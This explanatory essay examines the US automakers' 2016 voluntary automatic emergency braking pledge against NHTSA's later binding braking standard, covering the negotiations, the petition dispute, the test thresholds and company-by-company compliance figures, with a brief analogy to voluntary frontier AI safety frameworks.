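# Voluntary safety commitments versus binding rules: the automatic braking pledge and frontier AI

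## Voluntary commitments, safety rules and automatic braking

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is a car safety system that senses an imminent crash ahead, warns the driver, and applies the brakes if the driver does not. In 2016 twenty carmakers promised to fit it to nearly all the new cars and light trucks they sell in the United States, though no law required it. In 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, adopted a standard requiring a much more capable version.

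On November 24, 2026, the agency announced in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* a proposal to move major carmakers' deadline for meeting its automatic braking standard from September 2029 to September 2031. On December 2, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research and testing body that car insurers fund, reported in *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) that the carmakers had met the last target of their voluntary pledge.

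The pledge was much easier to meet than the standard. A braking system could satisfy the pledge by cutting a car's speed by 10 mph in one of two low-speed tests, whereas the standard requires it to avoid collisions at up to 62 mph and detect pedestrians in the dark. Even so, the carmakers had fitted some form of AEB to nearly every new vehicle before any of them had to comply with the standard.

### Between a promise and a rule

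A voluntary commitment is a public promise by firms to meet a standard that no law requires of them. A binding rule is a requirement that a legislature or an agency acting under a statute imposes, with penalties for breach. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Rulemaking Process* explains that an American agency needs authority from Congress to make such rules, and that Congress may give it broad discretion or a precise order with a deadline. Agencies also issue guidance, which tells the public how they read the law or plan to use their powers but does not have the force of law.

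Several arrangements fall between voluntary commitments and binding rules. In a consumer ratings programme, a public or private body tests products and publishes the results. No firm has to do well, but firms that do badly may lose customers. In a negotiated agreement, a government and an industry settle terms together. Sometimes the outcome is only a promise, with an understanding that the government will hold off from regulating. By contrast, in the American procedure of negotiated rulemaking, a committee of affected interests drafts a proposal that the agency can then turn into law. An industry or a panel of experts may also write a code that a statute recognises. Joining may be optional, but a firm that follows the code gets some legal credit in a dispute with the regulator.

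The braking pledge was almost entirely voluntary. NHTSA helped to broker it and the carmakers agreed to report on their progress each year, but a company that fell behind faced no fine. In January 2016, three consumer groups (Consumer Watchdog, the Center for Auto Safety and Public Citizen) petitioned NHTSA for a compulsory standard, arguing that neither a voluntary commitment nor a ratings programme could replace one because neither is enforceable. The agency set out their argument and its reasons for refusing the petition in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking* (2017).

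### How automatic emergency braking works

An AEB system monitors the road with radar, cameras, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) or a combination of these. Software processes the signals to determine whether there is an object ahead, whether it is something that matters, such as another vehicle, and whether the car is about to hit it. The system's response then depends on what the driver does, and NHTSA distinguishes three functions.

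The first function, forward collision warning, alerts the driver with a dashboard light, a chime or a vibration, early enough for the driver to brake or steer. It does not apply the brakes. If the driver does nothing, crash imminent braking software signals the electronic brake controller, which applies them. If the driver brakes too weakly, the third function, dynamic brake support, adds the missing force. The carmakers' pledge covered the first two functions, while the 2024 standard includes tests that call for all three. Pedestrian AEB extends the same sequence to people on foot, who are harder to recognise than the back of a car.

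NHTSA's *Driver Assistance Technologies*, a guide for car buyers, classifies AEB as momentary help to a driver who stays fully responsible for steering, braking and accelerating, so AEB does not make a car self-driving.

Automatic braking is much harder at higher speeds. A car that brakes at a constant rate *a* from speed *v* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop. At a firm 7 metres per second squared, that is about 9 metres from 25 mph and about 55 metres from 62 mph. To avoid a stationary car, the system can wait until 0.8 seconds before impact at the lower speed, but must start braking two seconds before impact at the higher speed. The object is then six times as far away, and the driver may still be about to steer around it. If the system brakes too readily, the car may stop hard for no reason and be hit from behind. Designers therefore have to trade missed crashes against false alarms,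 and the tradeoff gets worse at higher speeds and in the dark. In November 2026, NHTSA reported that current systems had trouble avoiding contact consistently in those conditions in its preliminary tests of model year 2025 cars.

An automatic braking system that slows the car without stopping it is still worth having. Impact energy rises with the square of speed, so a car that hits a stationary obstacle at 15 mph instead of 25 mph carries only 36 percent as much energy into the collision.

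### The crashes at stake

AEB mainly addresses rear-end crashes, the most common kind of crash in the United States and one of the less deadly. According to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), which adopted the compulsory standard, rear-end crashes made up 32.5 percent of all crashes in 2019 but 7.1 percent of fatal ones. There were still 2,363 fatal rear-end crashes that year and about 595,000 that caused injuries.

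Pedestrian deaths are the larger toll. Motor vehicle crashes killed 6,272 pedestrians in 2019, 17 percent of all road deaths, up from 4,302 in 2010. About 77 percent of those deaths happened in the dark, so it matters a great deal whether AEB is tested at night. Even in principle, AEB could not have prevented all of them, because the front of a car or light truck struck the victim in only 65 percent of cases.

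There is good evidence that the technology reduces rear-end crashes. IIHS's *Better detection of large trucks, motorcycles would improve front crash prevention* uses police reports from 18 states for 2017 to 2021 to compare cars of model years 2016 to 2020 with and without forward collision warning and AEB. The equipped cars had 53 percent fewer rear-end crashes with other passenger vehicles, 41 percent fewer with motorcycles and 38 percent fewer with medium or heavy trucks. This comparison cannot wholly rule out that safer drivers chose better-equipped cars, but the differences are large. The estimated benefit of pedestrian AEB is smaller. NHTSA cites an IIHS figure of 25 to 27 percent fewer pedestrian crashes.

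### The regulator, the insurers' institute and the ratings

NHTSA, part of the Department of Transportation, writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, the minimum requirements for every new vehicle sold in the United States. The AEB standard is number 127, usually called FMVSS 127. Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, each standard must be practicable, meet a need for safety and be stated in objective terms. In practice, stating a standard in objective terms means setting a test that a car either passes or fails.

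In the United States, each manufacturer certifies that its own vehicles meet all applicable standards, a practice known as self-certification. NHTSA does not approve vehicles in advance, whereas in the European system an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone may sell it. NHTSA's Office of Vehicle Safety Compliance later tests new vehicles at random, according to the agency's *OVSC Mission*. A manufacturer whose vehicles fall short must notify the agency, tell owners and dealers, and provide a remedy, duties covered in two chapters of NHTSA's *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026).

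Under both the pledge and the federal standard, the company itself says that its cars perform as they should. If that turns out to be false, the company can face penalties and a recall under the standard, but only bad publicity under the pledge.

IIHS is a nonprofit with no legal power over carmakers. It is supported entirely by insurers and their associations, and insurers have a direct interest in reducing crashes because they pay for much of the damage. Its main tool is its published ratings. When it began rating front crash prevention systems in September 2013, with tests at 12 and 25 mph, IIHS (2013) said it aimed to help buyers decide which features to consider and to encourage carmakers to adopt the technology faster. The pledge later took its braking requirement from those tests. IIHS and NHTSA brokered the pledge together, so neither is an independent judge of its success.

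NHTSA also runs a ratings scheme, the New Car Assessment Program (NCAP), which informs buyers but sets no binding requirements. It awards stars for performance in crash tests. For newer technology, it has mostly recorded whether a car has a recommended feature: forward collision warning from model year 2011, and the two braking functions from model year 2018. Carmakers covet five-star ratings, according to Claims Journal's *NHTSA Agrees to Industry Request to Delay New Car Rating Updates* (2025), so changes to the scheme matter to them. NHTSA had planned to add pedestrian AEB with model year 2026, but delayed the change by a year after a trade group for nearly all major carmakers complained that the agency had not published its pedestrian crash test procedures.

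Ratings seem to get a technology into most new vehicles, but adoption then stalls. NHTSA reported that about 65 percent of new vehicles met the programme's tests for braking behind another vehicle. Two earlier technologies, electronic stability control (which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid) and rear visibility systems, reached only about 70 percent while NCAP was promoting them. The agency doubted that pedestrian AEB would reach even that level, because it protects someone other than the people in the car. Buyers may be less willing to pay to protect strangers than to protect their own families.

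### How a safety standard becomes law

Rulemaking is the legal procedure by which an American agency proposes, consults on and adopts a binding rule. George Soodoo, a former division chief at NHTSA, describes the agency's version in *A Primer on the NHTSA Rulemaking Process*. Together with the department's own guide, it gives roughly this order of events:

1. Congress orders a rule, a company or member of the public petitions for one, or NHTSA decides to act on its own initiative.
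2. NHTSA's staff count the crashes in question, develop tests and work out what a vehicle must do to pass them.
3. They estimate costs and benefits, and the Office of Management and Budget, part of the White House, reviews the analysis.
4. The agency publishes a notice of proposed rulemaking in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, with its reasons and usually a draft text.
5. Anyone may comment, generally for 60 days. Comments with data behind them carry the most weight.
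6. The agency publishes a final rule and answers the significant objections. It may soften its proposal at this point, but to make it stricter it has to consult again.
7. The rule takes effect, normally at least 30 days later. The date by which firms must comply can be years after that.
8. Opponents may petition the agency to reconsider, within 45 days of the final rule, or challenge it in court.

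Congress ordered the AEB rule in November 2021. NHTSA published its proposal in June 2023 and the final rule in May 2024, with compliance due in September 2029. That deadline falls almost eight years after the order, and the agency had begun its research long before then. In April 2026, the lawyers Harris, Cheatum and Brown wrote in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* that litigation, further regulatory action and a freeze by the Trump administration had left carmakers unsure when the rule would take effect and in what form. The proposal of November 2026 opens another round at step four, but 2029 remains the legal deadline unless the agency completes that round.

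Estimates of how long rulemaking usually takes depend on which steps they include. Soodoo puts the average at about five years for an issue of medium complexity. In its 2017 refusal of the petition, NHTSA said that the process often takes six to ten years, from research through rulemaking to full implementation in new vehicles. The agency had a reason to stress the delay because it was defending its decision not to start a rulemaking, but the AEB standard has been consistent with its estimate. With a 2031 deadline, the standard would take close to ten years, counting only from Congress's order.

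### Frontier AI and the question of promises

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their safety promises also began as voluntary. Several publish a frontier safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do when it finds them.

In both industries, the firms making the promises compete with one another, and safety costs money. A firm that quietly does less may still benefit from the public trust that its rivals' efforts earn, which economists call free riding. Regulatory threat, the chance firms see of a costlier binding rule if they do not act, pushes the other way. It is hard to establish how far either force explains what firms do, because some would have made the same changes without any promise. Carmakers were already selling cars with automatic braking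 before 2016. Crediting the pledge with a result therefore requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without it. With that caution, the braking pledge can help show when a promise among competitors brings safety sooner than a rule would, and when it stalls.

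## How the braking pledge was negotiated

NHTSA was under pressure over automatic braking before any carmaker made a promise. In May 2015 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes, adopted a report on rear-end crashes. According to an Associated Press story in Claims Journal, the board wrote that NHTSA's "slow and insufficient action" to require collision warning and automatic braking, and to set standards for them, had contributed to how often such crashes happened.

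The board's formal requests were milder. Its *Safety Recommendation* (2015), a letter from that June, asked NHTSA to test the systems at a range of speeds, including high ones, and to add a performance score to its star ratings and to new cars' window labels. It did not ask for a rule requiring AEB in passenger cars. The board even closed an older recommendation for a rule on collision warning in those cars, judging that NHTSA had taken acceptable alternative action.

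On September 11, 2015, NHTSA and IIHS announced that ten carmakers had committed to making AEB standard on all their new vehicles. The ten, which included General Motors, Ford, Toyota and Volkswagen, accounted for 57 percent of US light-vehicle sales in 2014, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *U.S. DOT and IIHS Announce Historic Commitment from 10 Automakers* (2015). The commitment did not yet have a deadline or define what counted as AEB. At the time, AEB was standard on only 1 percent of cars sold in the United States, according to *Regulating safety in a semi-autonomous world*, by the consultant Graig. On other models it was an option, often an expensive one; Subaru sold it on the Impreza as part of a $2,895 package.

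Carmakers had their own reasons to sign. IIHS already required automatic braking for its highest award, Top Safety Pick, and Mark Rosekind, the head of NHTSA, said that regulation remained an option. Some safety advocates thought the pledge's only purpose was to avoid regulation. IEEE Spectrum's *10 Automakers Promise Automatic Emergency Braking in All Their U.S. Cars* reported their suspicion of a "backroom deal" and said that Clarence Ditlow of the Center for Auto Safety had demanded a compulsory standard that would trigger recalls.

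### Bargaining over the terms

A working group began meeting in October 2015 to settle the details. NHTSA, IIHS, the Canadian regulator, sixteen carmakers and the carmakers' two trade associations took part. Consumer groups did not attend, but NHTSA met several of them separately on January 29, 2016, three days before the working group's sixth meeting.

The law required NHTSA to publish minutes of these talks. NHTSA later wrote that it had placed them in its public docket to keep people informed, but when the Associated Press first looked, the docket held only the minutes of the first meeting. The AP eventually obtained minutes of four meetings, and *Auto industry, regulators move slowly on automatic braking* (Lowy, 2016) described the concessions in them.

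By its November 12 meeting, the group was considering a definition of AEB that required a system to slow the car by only 5 mph before a collision. The carmakers wanted that threshold, according to the Associated Press' *What We Know about talks on car automatic braking systems* (2016). Each company could leave out 5 percent of its vehicles, and the group discussed a further exemption for models due for redesign or withdrawal. The group agreed to start talks on timing from "the latest date submitted by any automaker", according to the earlier version of the story that Claims Journal ran.

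On December 9, some carmakers said they could not reach 95 percent of their vehicles until the model year beginning in September 2025. NHTSA and IIHS objected that this "was too late for this effort to be seen as a serious effort". The group then polled the carmakers on a September 2022 date instead.

The regulators won most of the argument about the date. NHTSA's head of vehicle safety research entered the final letters in the docket (Beuse, 2016, *Docket Submission of Commitments to Advancing Automatic Emergency Braking Technology*). They set a deadline of 2022 for most vehicles and 2025 for heavier pickups and vans, with an optional extension to 2024 for manual transmissions. The letters also kept the 5 percent allowance and the redesign exemption. A system could still qualify by slowing the vehicle by 5 mph in both of two tests, or by more than 10 mph in one.

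Starting from the latest date any carmaker offers makes the deadline less ambitious. If every company must accept the deadline, the slowest one has a veto, and it gains by naming a later date than it needs because rivals and regulators cannot easily check its production plans. The fastest companies have little reason to resist a late deadline, because they can go ahead on their own schedule. In 2016 Toyota expected to have AEB on 25 of its 30 models by 2017, and Volvo expected to have it on all of its models by 2018, so the 2022 deadline mattered mainly for companies further behind.

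The same procedure makes joining easy, and all sixteen carmakers in the working group signed. The pledge lists twenty signatories because it counts Audi, Porsche, Kia and Maserati separately from the groups they belong to. Together the signatories made more than 99 percent of US light-vehicle sales, so almost no other carmaker could undercut them by selling cars without the equipment. The pledge also brought the technology to cheap cars by including all models, and Deborah Hersman of the National Safety Council praised it for that reason at the launch in March 2016, as IIHS reported.

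The exemptions eased the tradeoff between getting more companies to join and demanding more of them. The group gave manual cars and heavier trucks more time so that it wouldn't have to delay the deadline for all other vehicles. It found no similar solution for braking performance, and the same low threshold applied to every company.

### Why NHTSA preferred a pledge

According to Graig, Rosekind said in 2015 that a pledge was worth pursuing only if it worked sooner than a rule would. NHTSA's *AEB FactSheet* (2016) gave 2025 as the earliest the agency could realistically put a rule into effect. IIHS added that a complicated regulation could be too rigid for a fast-changing technology.

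The choice also had a longer history. In *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (2017), the legal scholars Mashaw and Harfst argue that NHTSA had spent decades learning to avoid rules that carmakers would fight. Congress gave the agency its powers in 1966 so that it could force companies to develop safety technology they would not otherwise pursue, but the courts, the White House and Congress itself each later made that hard.

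NHTSA lost six of the ten rulemaking cases that went to judgment between 1968 and 1978, including those on antilock brakes and on passive restraints such as airbags. Judges wanted real-world evidence that a technology was practicable, but little existed for technologies that carmakers had not yet adopted.

A court decision had led carmakers to fit ignition interlocks, which stopped a car from starting until its occupants buckled up. In 1974 Congress responded to drivers' anger by banning NHTSA from requiring interlocks, and at the same time strengthened the agency's power to order recalls. Later Congresses ordered NHTSA to write particular rules but did not protect those rules from challenge in court.

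From 1981 the Reagan administration scrapped or weakened many of NHTSA's rules and required extensive cost-benefit analysis of new ones. Later presidents kept that requirement in some form. Reagan's appointees could also stall a rule without rejecting it. An engineer at the agency recalled that the administrator kept sending back a proposal for child-resistant hooks, which would have cost a dollar per car, and asking for a hook that cost 97 cents.

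When NHTSA returned to rulemaking after 2000, it mostly required what the industry was already doing. The clearest case is electronic stability control. Carmakers had fitted it to 29 percent of model year 2006 vehicles and planned to reach 71 percent by 2011, and 98 percent of existing systems met the proposed standard. NHTSA finished the rule seven months after proposing it, and no carmaker had much reason to sue. Mashaw and Harfst estimate that without the rule, the industry would have reached full adoption by 2015 at the latest, instead of by model year 2012.

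They discuss the braking agreement at a stage when ten carmakers had joined but the group had not yet settled its terms. They say it had some features of a rule, since the parties were working on a timetable and performance criteria, but no one suggested that it would be legally enforceable. They allow that the approach "may be perfectly sensible", because it spared NHTSA White House review and lawsuits, and companies treated as partners might do more than they had promised.

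Even so, they doubt that voluntary agreements and consumer information can replace compulsory standards. They argue that regulation helped create buyers' demand for safety, and that without NHTSA's long campaign for passive restraints, the airbag industry might have disappeared before drivers learned to want airbags. They also note that carmakers were lobbying for fuel-economy and emissions credits in return for fitting crash-avoidance technology, and would not need those credits if the market gave them enough reason to fit it. They think NHTSA had become too timid, waiting until a technology was widespread before requiring it.

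AEB's readiness for a rule in 2015 was less clear than either side suggested. Few cars had it as standard equipment, so NHTSA could not simply copy industry practice, as it had with stability control. But dozens of models offered it as an option, and IIHS had tested it extensively. Joan Claybrook, who ran NHTSA under President Carter, agreed that rulemaking was too slow and blamed the White House's cost-benefit demands. She argued that an AEB rule could move faster than most because the government would not have to prove the technology was feasible.

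### The petition and the lawsuit

On January 13, 2016, while the talks were still under way, Claybrook, Consumer Watchdog and the Center for Auto Safety petitioned NHTSA for a rule. (NHTSA lists Public Citizen, of which Claybrook was president emeritus, as the third petitioner.) They objected that nobody could enforce a pledge and argued that the agency had already shown a standard to be feasible. NHTSA had studied the technology for years, included it in its ratings and, in October 2015, agreed to begin a rulemaking on AEB for heavy trucks.

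The petitioners wrote again in May, after the carmakers had signed. Their letter, the Center for Auto Safety's *January 12, 2016 Petition Requesting AEB Rulemaking* (2016), attacks the finished pledge in detail:

- A system could qualify by slowing a car from 12 mph to 2 mph and still hitting the vehicle ahead, while Honda was already selling one that could stop from 40 mph.
- The pledge left out dynamic brake support.
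- It provided for no compliance testing. A company whose system fell short would not have to recall anything, and any company could abandon its promise at will.
- In a rulemaking, NHTSA would have had to publish its estimates of lives saved and explain why it had chosen such a weak test.
- The deadlines were six to ten years away, while the transportation secretary, Anthony Foxx, had recently said that rulemaking took three to four years.

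Some of this was overstated. The petitioners complained that the pledge did not mention reporting by carmakers, but the signed letters committed each company to an annual report. Foxx's estimate covered writing a rule, not the years carmakers then get to comply. The petitioners also predicted that weak targets would keep the technology at a low level, yet their own examples showed companies quickly surpassing those targets. Their stronger point was that the slowest companies could rely on marginal systems until the 2023 model year and still meet the pledge.

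NHTSA had 120 days to grant or deny the petition and missed the deadline. The petitioners sued on November 23, 2016, according to Public Citizen's *Consumer Advocates Sue NHTSA for Ignoring Automatic Emergency Braking Petition*. They asked the federal district court in Washington to make the agency decide on the petition, not to order a rule. Consumer Watchdog's *Safety Groups Challenge NHTSA On Auto-Brake Pact* quotes Claybrook: "Voluntary standards don't work." In Consumer Watchdog's *Consumer Groups Sue NHTSA to Fast-Track Automated Emergency Braking*, the group's founder, Harvey Rosenfield, complained that NHTSA had spent the year on driverless vehicles while leaving a technology that was ready to save lives to "the whims of the auto companies".

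### NHTSA's refusal

The agency denied the petition eight weeks later, on January 18, 2017, two days before the Obama administration left office. NHTSA gave eight numbered reasons, which in short were:

1. Its ratings programme was already leading carmakers to install AEB and improve it.
2. The pledge, together with the ratings published by IIHS and Consumer Reports, was magnifying that effect.
3. The combined benefits would be substantially similar to those of a rule.
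4. There was no evidence of a market failure that would justify starting a rulemaking.
5. AEB would become standard sooner than under a rule, perhaps by three years.
6. The earlier date would prevent additional crashes and injuries.
7. Other rules deserved priority, including those on AEB for heavy vehicles and on radio communication between cars.
8. The agency could start a rulemaking later if one proved necessary.

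NHTSA's argument about market failure is nearly circular. An executive order required agencies to identify the market failure that made a regulation necessary. NHTSA found none "on account of" the ratings and the pledge, but the government had helped to create both because most buyers were not getting AEB from the market. Foxx had warned in September 2015 that too few Americans would benefit if AEB remained an option or a feature of expensive models.

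A more charitable reading is that the pledge and the ratings had left too little of the problem to justify a rule. That holds only if their benefits were similar to a rule's, and the agency gave little support for this. Its denial did not estimate what a full rule would achieve. It said the petitioners had not shown that the benefits would differ, although they had compared the pledge's tests with stricter ones and pointed out that the pledge left out dynamic brake support. They had also cited NHTSA's own 2014 estimates that crash imminent braking would save 40 lives a year and dynamic brake support another 25. NHTSA recommended dynamic brake support in its ratings, but no carmaker had promised to fit it.

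NHTSA also did not address a more ordinary market failure. Automatic braking protects the people in the car ahead, who have no say in what the driver behind them buys. Mashaw and Harfst record that the agency was making a similar argument at the time in proposing to require radio communication between cars. It wrote that each purchase benefited society well beyond the buyer's own safety. The argument is stronger for radios, which are useless until other cars have them too, but it also applies to brakes.

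The appeal to priorities looks weak in hindsight. In 2015 the NTSB asked NHTSA to finish performance standards for collision avoidance systems in commercial vehicles as soon as possible, and it has repeated that recommendation seven times, most recently in September 2025. But the delay also weakens the petitioners' case. NHTSA granted the heavy-truck petition and denied the one for cars, yet a decade later there was still no rule for trucks, so granting the car petition in 2017 might not have produced a prompt rule either.

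NHTSA was right that a rule could come later. It denied the petition "without prejudice", which left the question open, and adopted a much more demanding standard in 2024. But it proposed that standard only after Congress had ordered one, and carmakers will not have to comply until 2029, twelve years after the denial, or 2031 if the agency's latest proposal goes through. In 2017 NHTSA had warned that setting a standard too early might stall innovation. In November 2026 its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, defended the proposed delay by saying that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected" (Perez 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). An earlier rule might not have sped up that progress, but between the pledge and the standard, no carmaker had a legal duty to improve its system.

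## What the carmakers promised and how they reported it

The pledge consists of twenty letters, one from each carmaker, which Beuse placed in NHTSA's public docket on March 25, 2016. They are nearly identical because the companies worked from a shared template, and several didn't finish filling it in. Fiat Chrysler and Maserati sent short notes saying they meant to conform, and attached copies that still had the placeholder "(Name of automaker)". Tesla called the text "industry-drafted". Each company made its promise "independently and voluntarily", so none was responsible for whether the others kept theirs.

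In each letter, the carmaker's main promise is to make AEB standard on "substantially all" new cars and light trucks. The rest of the letter sets out what counts as AEB, which vehicles the promise covers, and the deadline.

### What counted as automatic braking

The carmakers based the warning requirements on a test procedure that NHTSA already used in its ratings. The warning must come at least 2.4 seconds before the collision would happen if the vehicle ahead is slowing down, or at least 2.0 seconds before if that vehicle is simply moving more slowly. At a closing speed of 25 mph, two seconds is a gap of about 22 metres.

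NHTSA's procedure also includes a test with a stopped vehicle ahead, but a footnote in the letters excludes it, even though the pledge's braking test uses only a stopped vehicle. A car could therefore qualify even if it never warned its driver about a stopped vehicle.

The braking test comes from IIHS's *Autonomous Emergency Braking Test Protocol (Version I)* (2013). A car drives straight at a stationary inflatable dummy car while the driver holds a steady speed and does not brake. The road is flat, straight and dry, the weather is clear, and the sun is at least 15 degrees above the horizon. Testers make at least five valid runs at each of two speeds and average the speed the car loses before impact. If the car stops before reaching the dummy, they count the impact speed as zero.

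A system could qualify by cutting more than 10 mph at either test speed, or more than 5 mph at both.

The letters give the two test speeds as 12 and 24 mph, while the fact sheet that NHTSA (2016) issued with the pledge gives 12 and 25. Both refer to the same test, and its protocol sets the speeds at 20 and 40 km/h, which are 12.4 and 24.9 mph. The 24 in the letters probably comes from dropping the decimal in 24.9 instead of rounding.

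### How much the test demanded

A car's kinetic energy is proportional to the square of its speed, so the share that braking removes is 1 − (speed at impact ÷ speed before braking)². The table applies this formula to a car that barely qualifies, and also to the same 10 mph reduction from 62 mph, the top speed in the later federal standard.

| Braking | Speed before | Speed at impact | Energy removed |
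|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph in the slower test | 12 mph | 2 mph | 97% |
| 10 mph in the faster test | 25 mph | 15 mph | 64% |
| 5 mph in both tests: slower test | 12 mph | 7 mph | 66% |
| 5 mph in both tests: faster test | 25 mph | 20 mph | 36% |
| 10 mph at highway speed (not in the pledge) | 62 mph | 52 mph | 30% |

The car hits the obstacle in every row, but the same 10 mph reduction helps much less at highway speed. A car that slows from 62 to 52 mph hits with twelve times the energy of one that slows from 25 to 15 mph. The pledge did not require any braking above 25 mph.

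In a May 2016 letter, Consumer Watchdog (2016) and its fellow petitioners described a tougher test than the pledge's. They wrote that Europe's consumer ratings programme required a car to stop completely from 43.5 mph without touching a stationary vehicle. Those ratings were not binding either, so the pledge could have set a higher standard and remained voluntary.

But the low threshold is a poor guide to what carmakers installed. IIHS's *Vehicle-to-Vehicle Front Crash Prevention 2.0 Test Protocol* (2025) estimates that the two test scenarios match less than 3 percent of the police-reported rear-end crashes that AEB might affect. It also cites studies in which cars with AEB had 34 to 50 percent fewer such crashes. Both findings can be true only if most systems also prevent crashes in conditions the test doesn't cover.

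By 2022, most carmakers' standard systems were earning the higher "superior" rating in the IIHS test, according to IIHS's *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022). The test no longer separated good systems from mediocre ones, so IIHS dropped it from its award criteria and later introduced a replacement run at 31 to 43 mph. The pledge had no equivalent way to raise its requirements, so a system that passed the 2013 test still met the pledge in 2026.

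### Which vehicles counted, and by when

The letters divide vehicles by gross vehicle weight rating, the most a vehicle may weigh when fully loaded. The 2022 deadline applied to vehicles rated at 8,500 pounds or less, and the 2025 deadline to those between 8,501 and 10,000 pounds.

Both deadlines were less strict than they appear. In the letters, "2022" means the production year from September 1, 2022 to August 31, 2023, and a company conformed if 95 percent of the vehicles it built for the American market that year had AEB. NHTSA's fact sheet gave the deadline as September 1, 2022. IIHS now lists the deadlines as 2023 and 2026, which is closer to how the pledge worked.

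Carmakers could also leave some vehicles out of the calculation:

- police cars and other emergency vehicles
- models due for redesign or withdrawal within 12 months of the deadline, as long as any replacement had AEB
- cars with manual gearboxes, until the production year beginning in September 2024

These exemptions came on top of the 5 percent allowance. For example, a company that built 1,000,000 vehicles, including 20,000 police cars and 30,000 of a model it was about to redesign, would need AEB on 95 percent of the other 950,000, or 902,500. It could leave 97,500 vehicles without AEB, nearly 10 percent of its output, and still conform.

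The companies promised to make AEB standard, but their yearly figures counted every vehicle built with a conforming system, including those whose buyers had paid extra for it. Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products for shoppers, separately counted the models that had AEB standard on every version. NHTSA's *10 automakers equipped most of their 2018 vehicles with automatic emergency braking* lists Nissan as having AEB on 78 percent of the vehicles it built, while Consumer Reports found it standard on only 54 percent of Nissan's 2019 models. The difference mattered less as companies approached 95 percent, because few optional features sell that well.

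### Who reported, and who checked

From 2017, each company was to file a report in the public docket by October 31, giving the share of its vehicles that conformed. According to NHTSA, the reports used a standard format that listed how many vehicles the company had built in the period and how many complied with the agreement. NHTSA and IIHS published the results by company, and Consumer Reports helped monitor progress. IIHS published the later rounds, and did so jointly with Consumer Reports in 2021.

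The companies vouched for their own figures. IIHS wrote that manufacturers "must attest" that their systems met the performance requirements, and none of the seven yearly announcements from 2017 to 2023 mentions an audit of the production counts. IIHS ran its own braking tests for its ratings, so a company that claimed a useless system conformed would have risked exposure. Consumer Reports could see from published specifications which models came with AEB. But neither organization could easily verify how many vehicles were built with it.

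Some of the published figures are inconsistent or need qualification. In its first announcement, in 2017, NHTSA gave BMW's share as 58 percent, Kia's as 5 and Ford's as 2. Its 2019 table lists 28, 11 and 1 for the same year, with no explanation. In its letter, BMW promised to report vehicles "with an AEB system", while the other carmakers promised to report vehicles that conform to the specifications. That might account for BMW's higher first figure, but not for the increase in Kia's. Tesla's 99.8 percent for 2017 included cars on which AEB was switched off for part of the year.

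Other errors made companies look worse than they were. Jaguar Land Rover's share was zero four years in a row, although Consumer Reports found AEB standard on 62 percent of its 2019 models and all of its 2021 models. The company had not reported that its systems met the pledge's requirements, according to IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020). Volvo fitted low-speed braking to every car it sold in 2017 but could count only 68 percent toward the pledge, because the rest lacked the required warning.

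A company could stop reporting once it had conformed, and the letters add that it would then "expect to be deemed as having fulfilled" its commitment. Taken literally, this means a company had to conform for only one year. Honda reached 96 percent in 2021 and fell to 93 percent in 2022, which IIHS attributed to supply chain problems. Honda kept reporting and reached 100 percent a year later. BMW and Tesla had already stopped reporting, so a similar dip at either company would not have appeared in the docket.

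For companies that fell behind, the only consequence in the scheme itself was publicity. Consumer Reports was the bluntest. In 2020 its vice president for advocacy, David Friedman, said that the laggards, "especially Fiat Chrysler", must explain exactly how they would catch up. In Consumer Reports' *Joint IIHS-CR release* on the 2021 figures, Friedman said that Stellantis, General Motors and others "really need to pick up the pace". (Fiat Chrysler had by then merged with Peugeot to form Stellantis.)

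NHTSA kept its power to order recalls under the pledge, since each letter leaves the company's obligations under federal law unchanged. That power covers vehicles that break a federal standard and vehicles with safety defects. No standard yet required AEB, so NHTSA could order an AEB recall only for a safety defect. A system that braked hard for no reason could count as a defect. One that worked as its maker intended but cut speed by only 4 mph probably could not, and selling a car with no AEB was legal. NHTSA therefore had no power to make a carmaker keep its promise.

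### The yearly results

About 30 percent of the new vehicles these companies built in the 2017 production year had conforming AEB. The share rose to about half in 2018, and the number of vehicles with it passed 9.5 million in 2019. The table gives each company's percentage for vehicles of 8,500 pounds or less. The figures for 2017 to 2019 come from NHTSA's 2019 table, and those for later years come from IIHS, ending with *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023). Each production year runs from September 1 of the previous year to August 31.

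| Carmaker | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100* | 100* |
| Mercedes-Benz | 96 | 96 | 99 | 97 | 97 | 97 | 100 |
| Volvo | 68 | 93 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Audi | 73 | 87 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 95+ | 95+ |
| BMW | 28 | 49 | 84 | 99 | 99 | 99* | 99* |
| Subaru | 47 | 57 | 84 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Volkswagen | 36 | 69 | 92 | 98 | 98 | 95+ | 95+ |
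| Toyota | 56 | 90 | 92 | 97 | 97 | 95+ | 95+* |
| Hyundai | 9 | 18 | 78 | 96 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Mazda | 24 | 61 | 80 | 96 | 96 | 95+ | 95+ |
| Honda | 30 | 61 | 86 | 94 | 96 | 93 | 100 |
| Ford | 1 | 6 | 65 | 91 | 96 | 98 | 98 |
| Nissan | 14 | 78 | 86 | 93 | 93 | 100 | 100 |
| Mitsubishi | 3 | 6 | 5 | 39 | 92 | 99 | 100 |
| Stellantis (Fiat Chrysler until 2021) | 6 | 10 | 10 | 14 | 43 | 96 | 96* |
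| Kia | 11 | 13 | 59 | 75 | 89 | 94 | 100 |
| General Motors | 20 | 24 | 29 | 47 | 58 | 73 | 98 |
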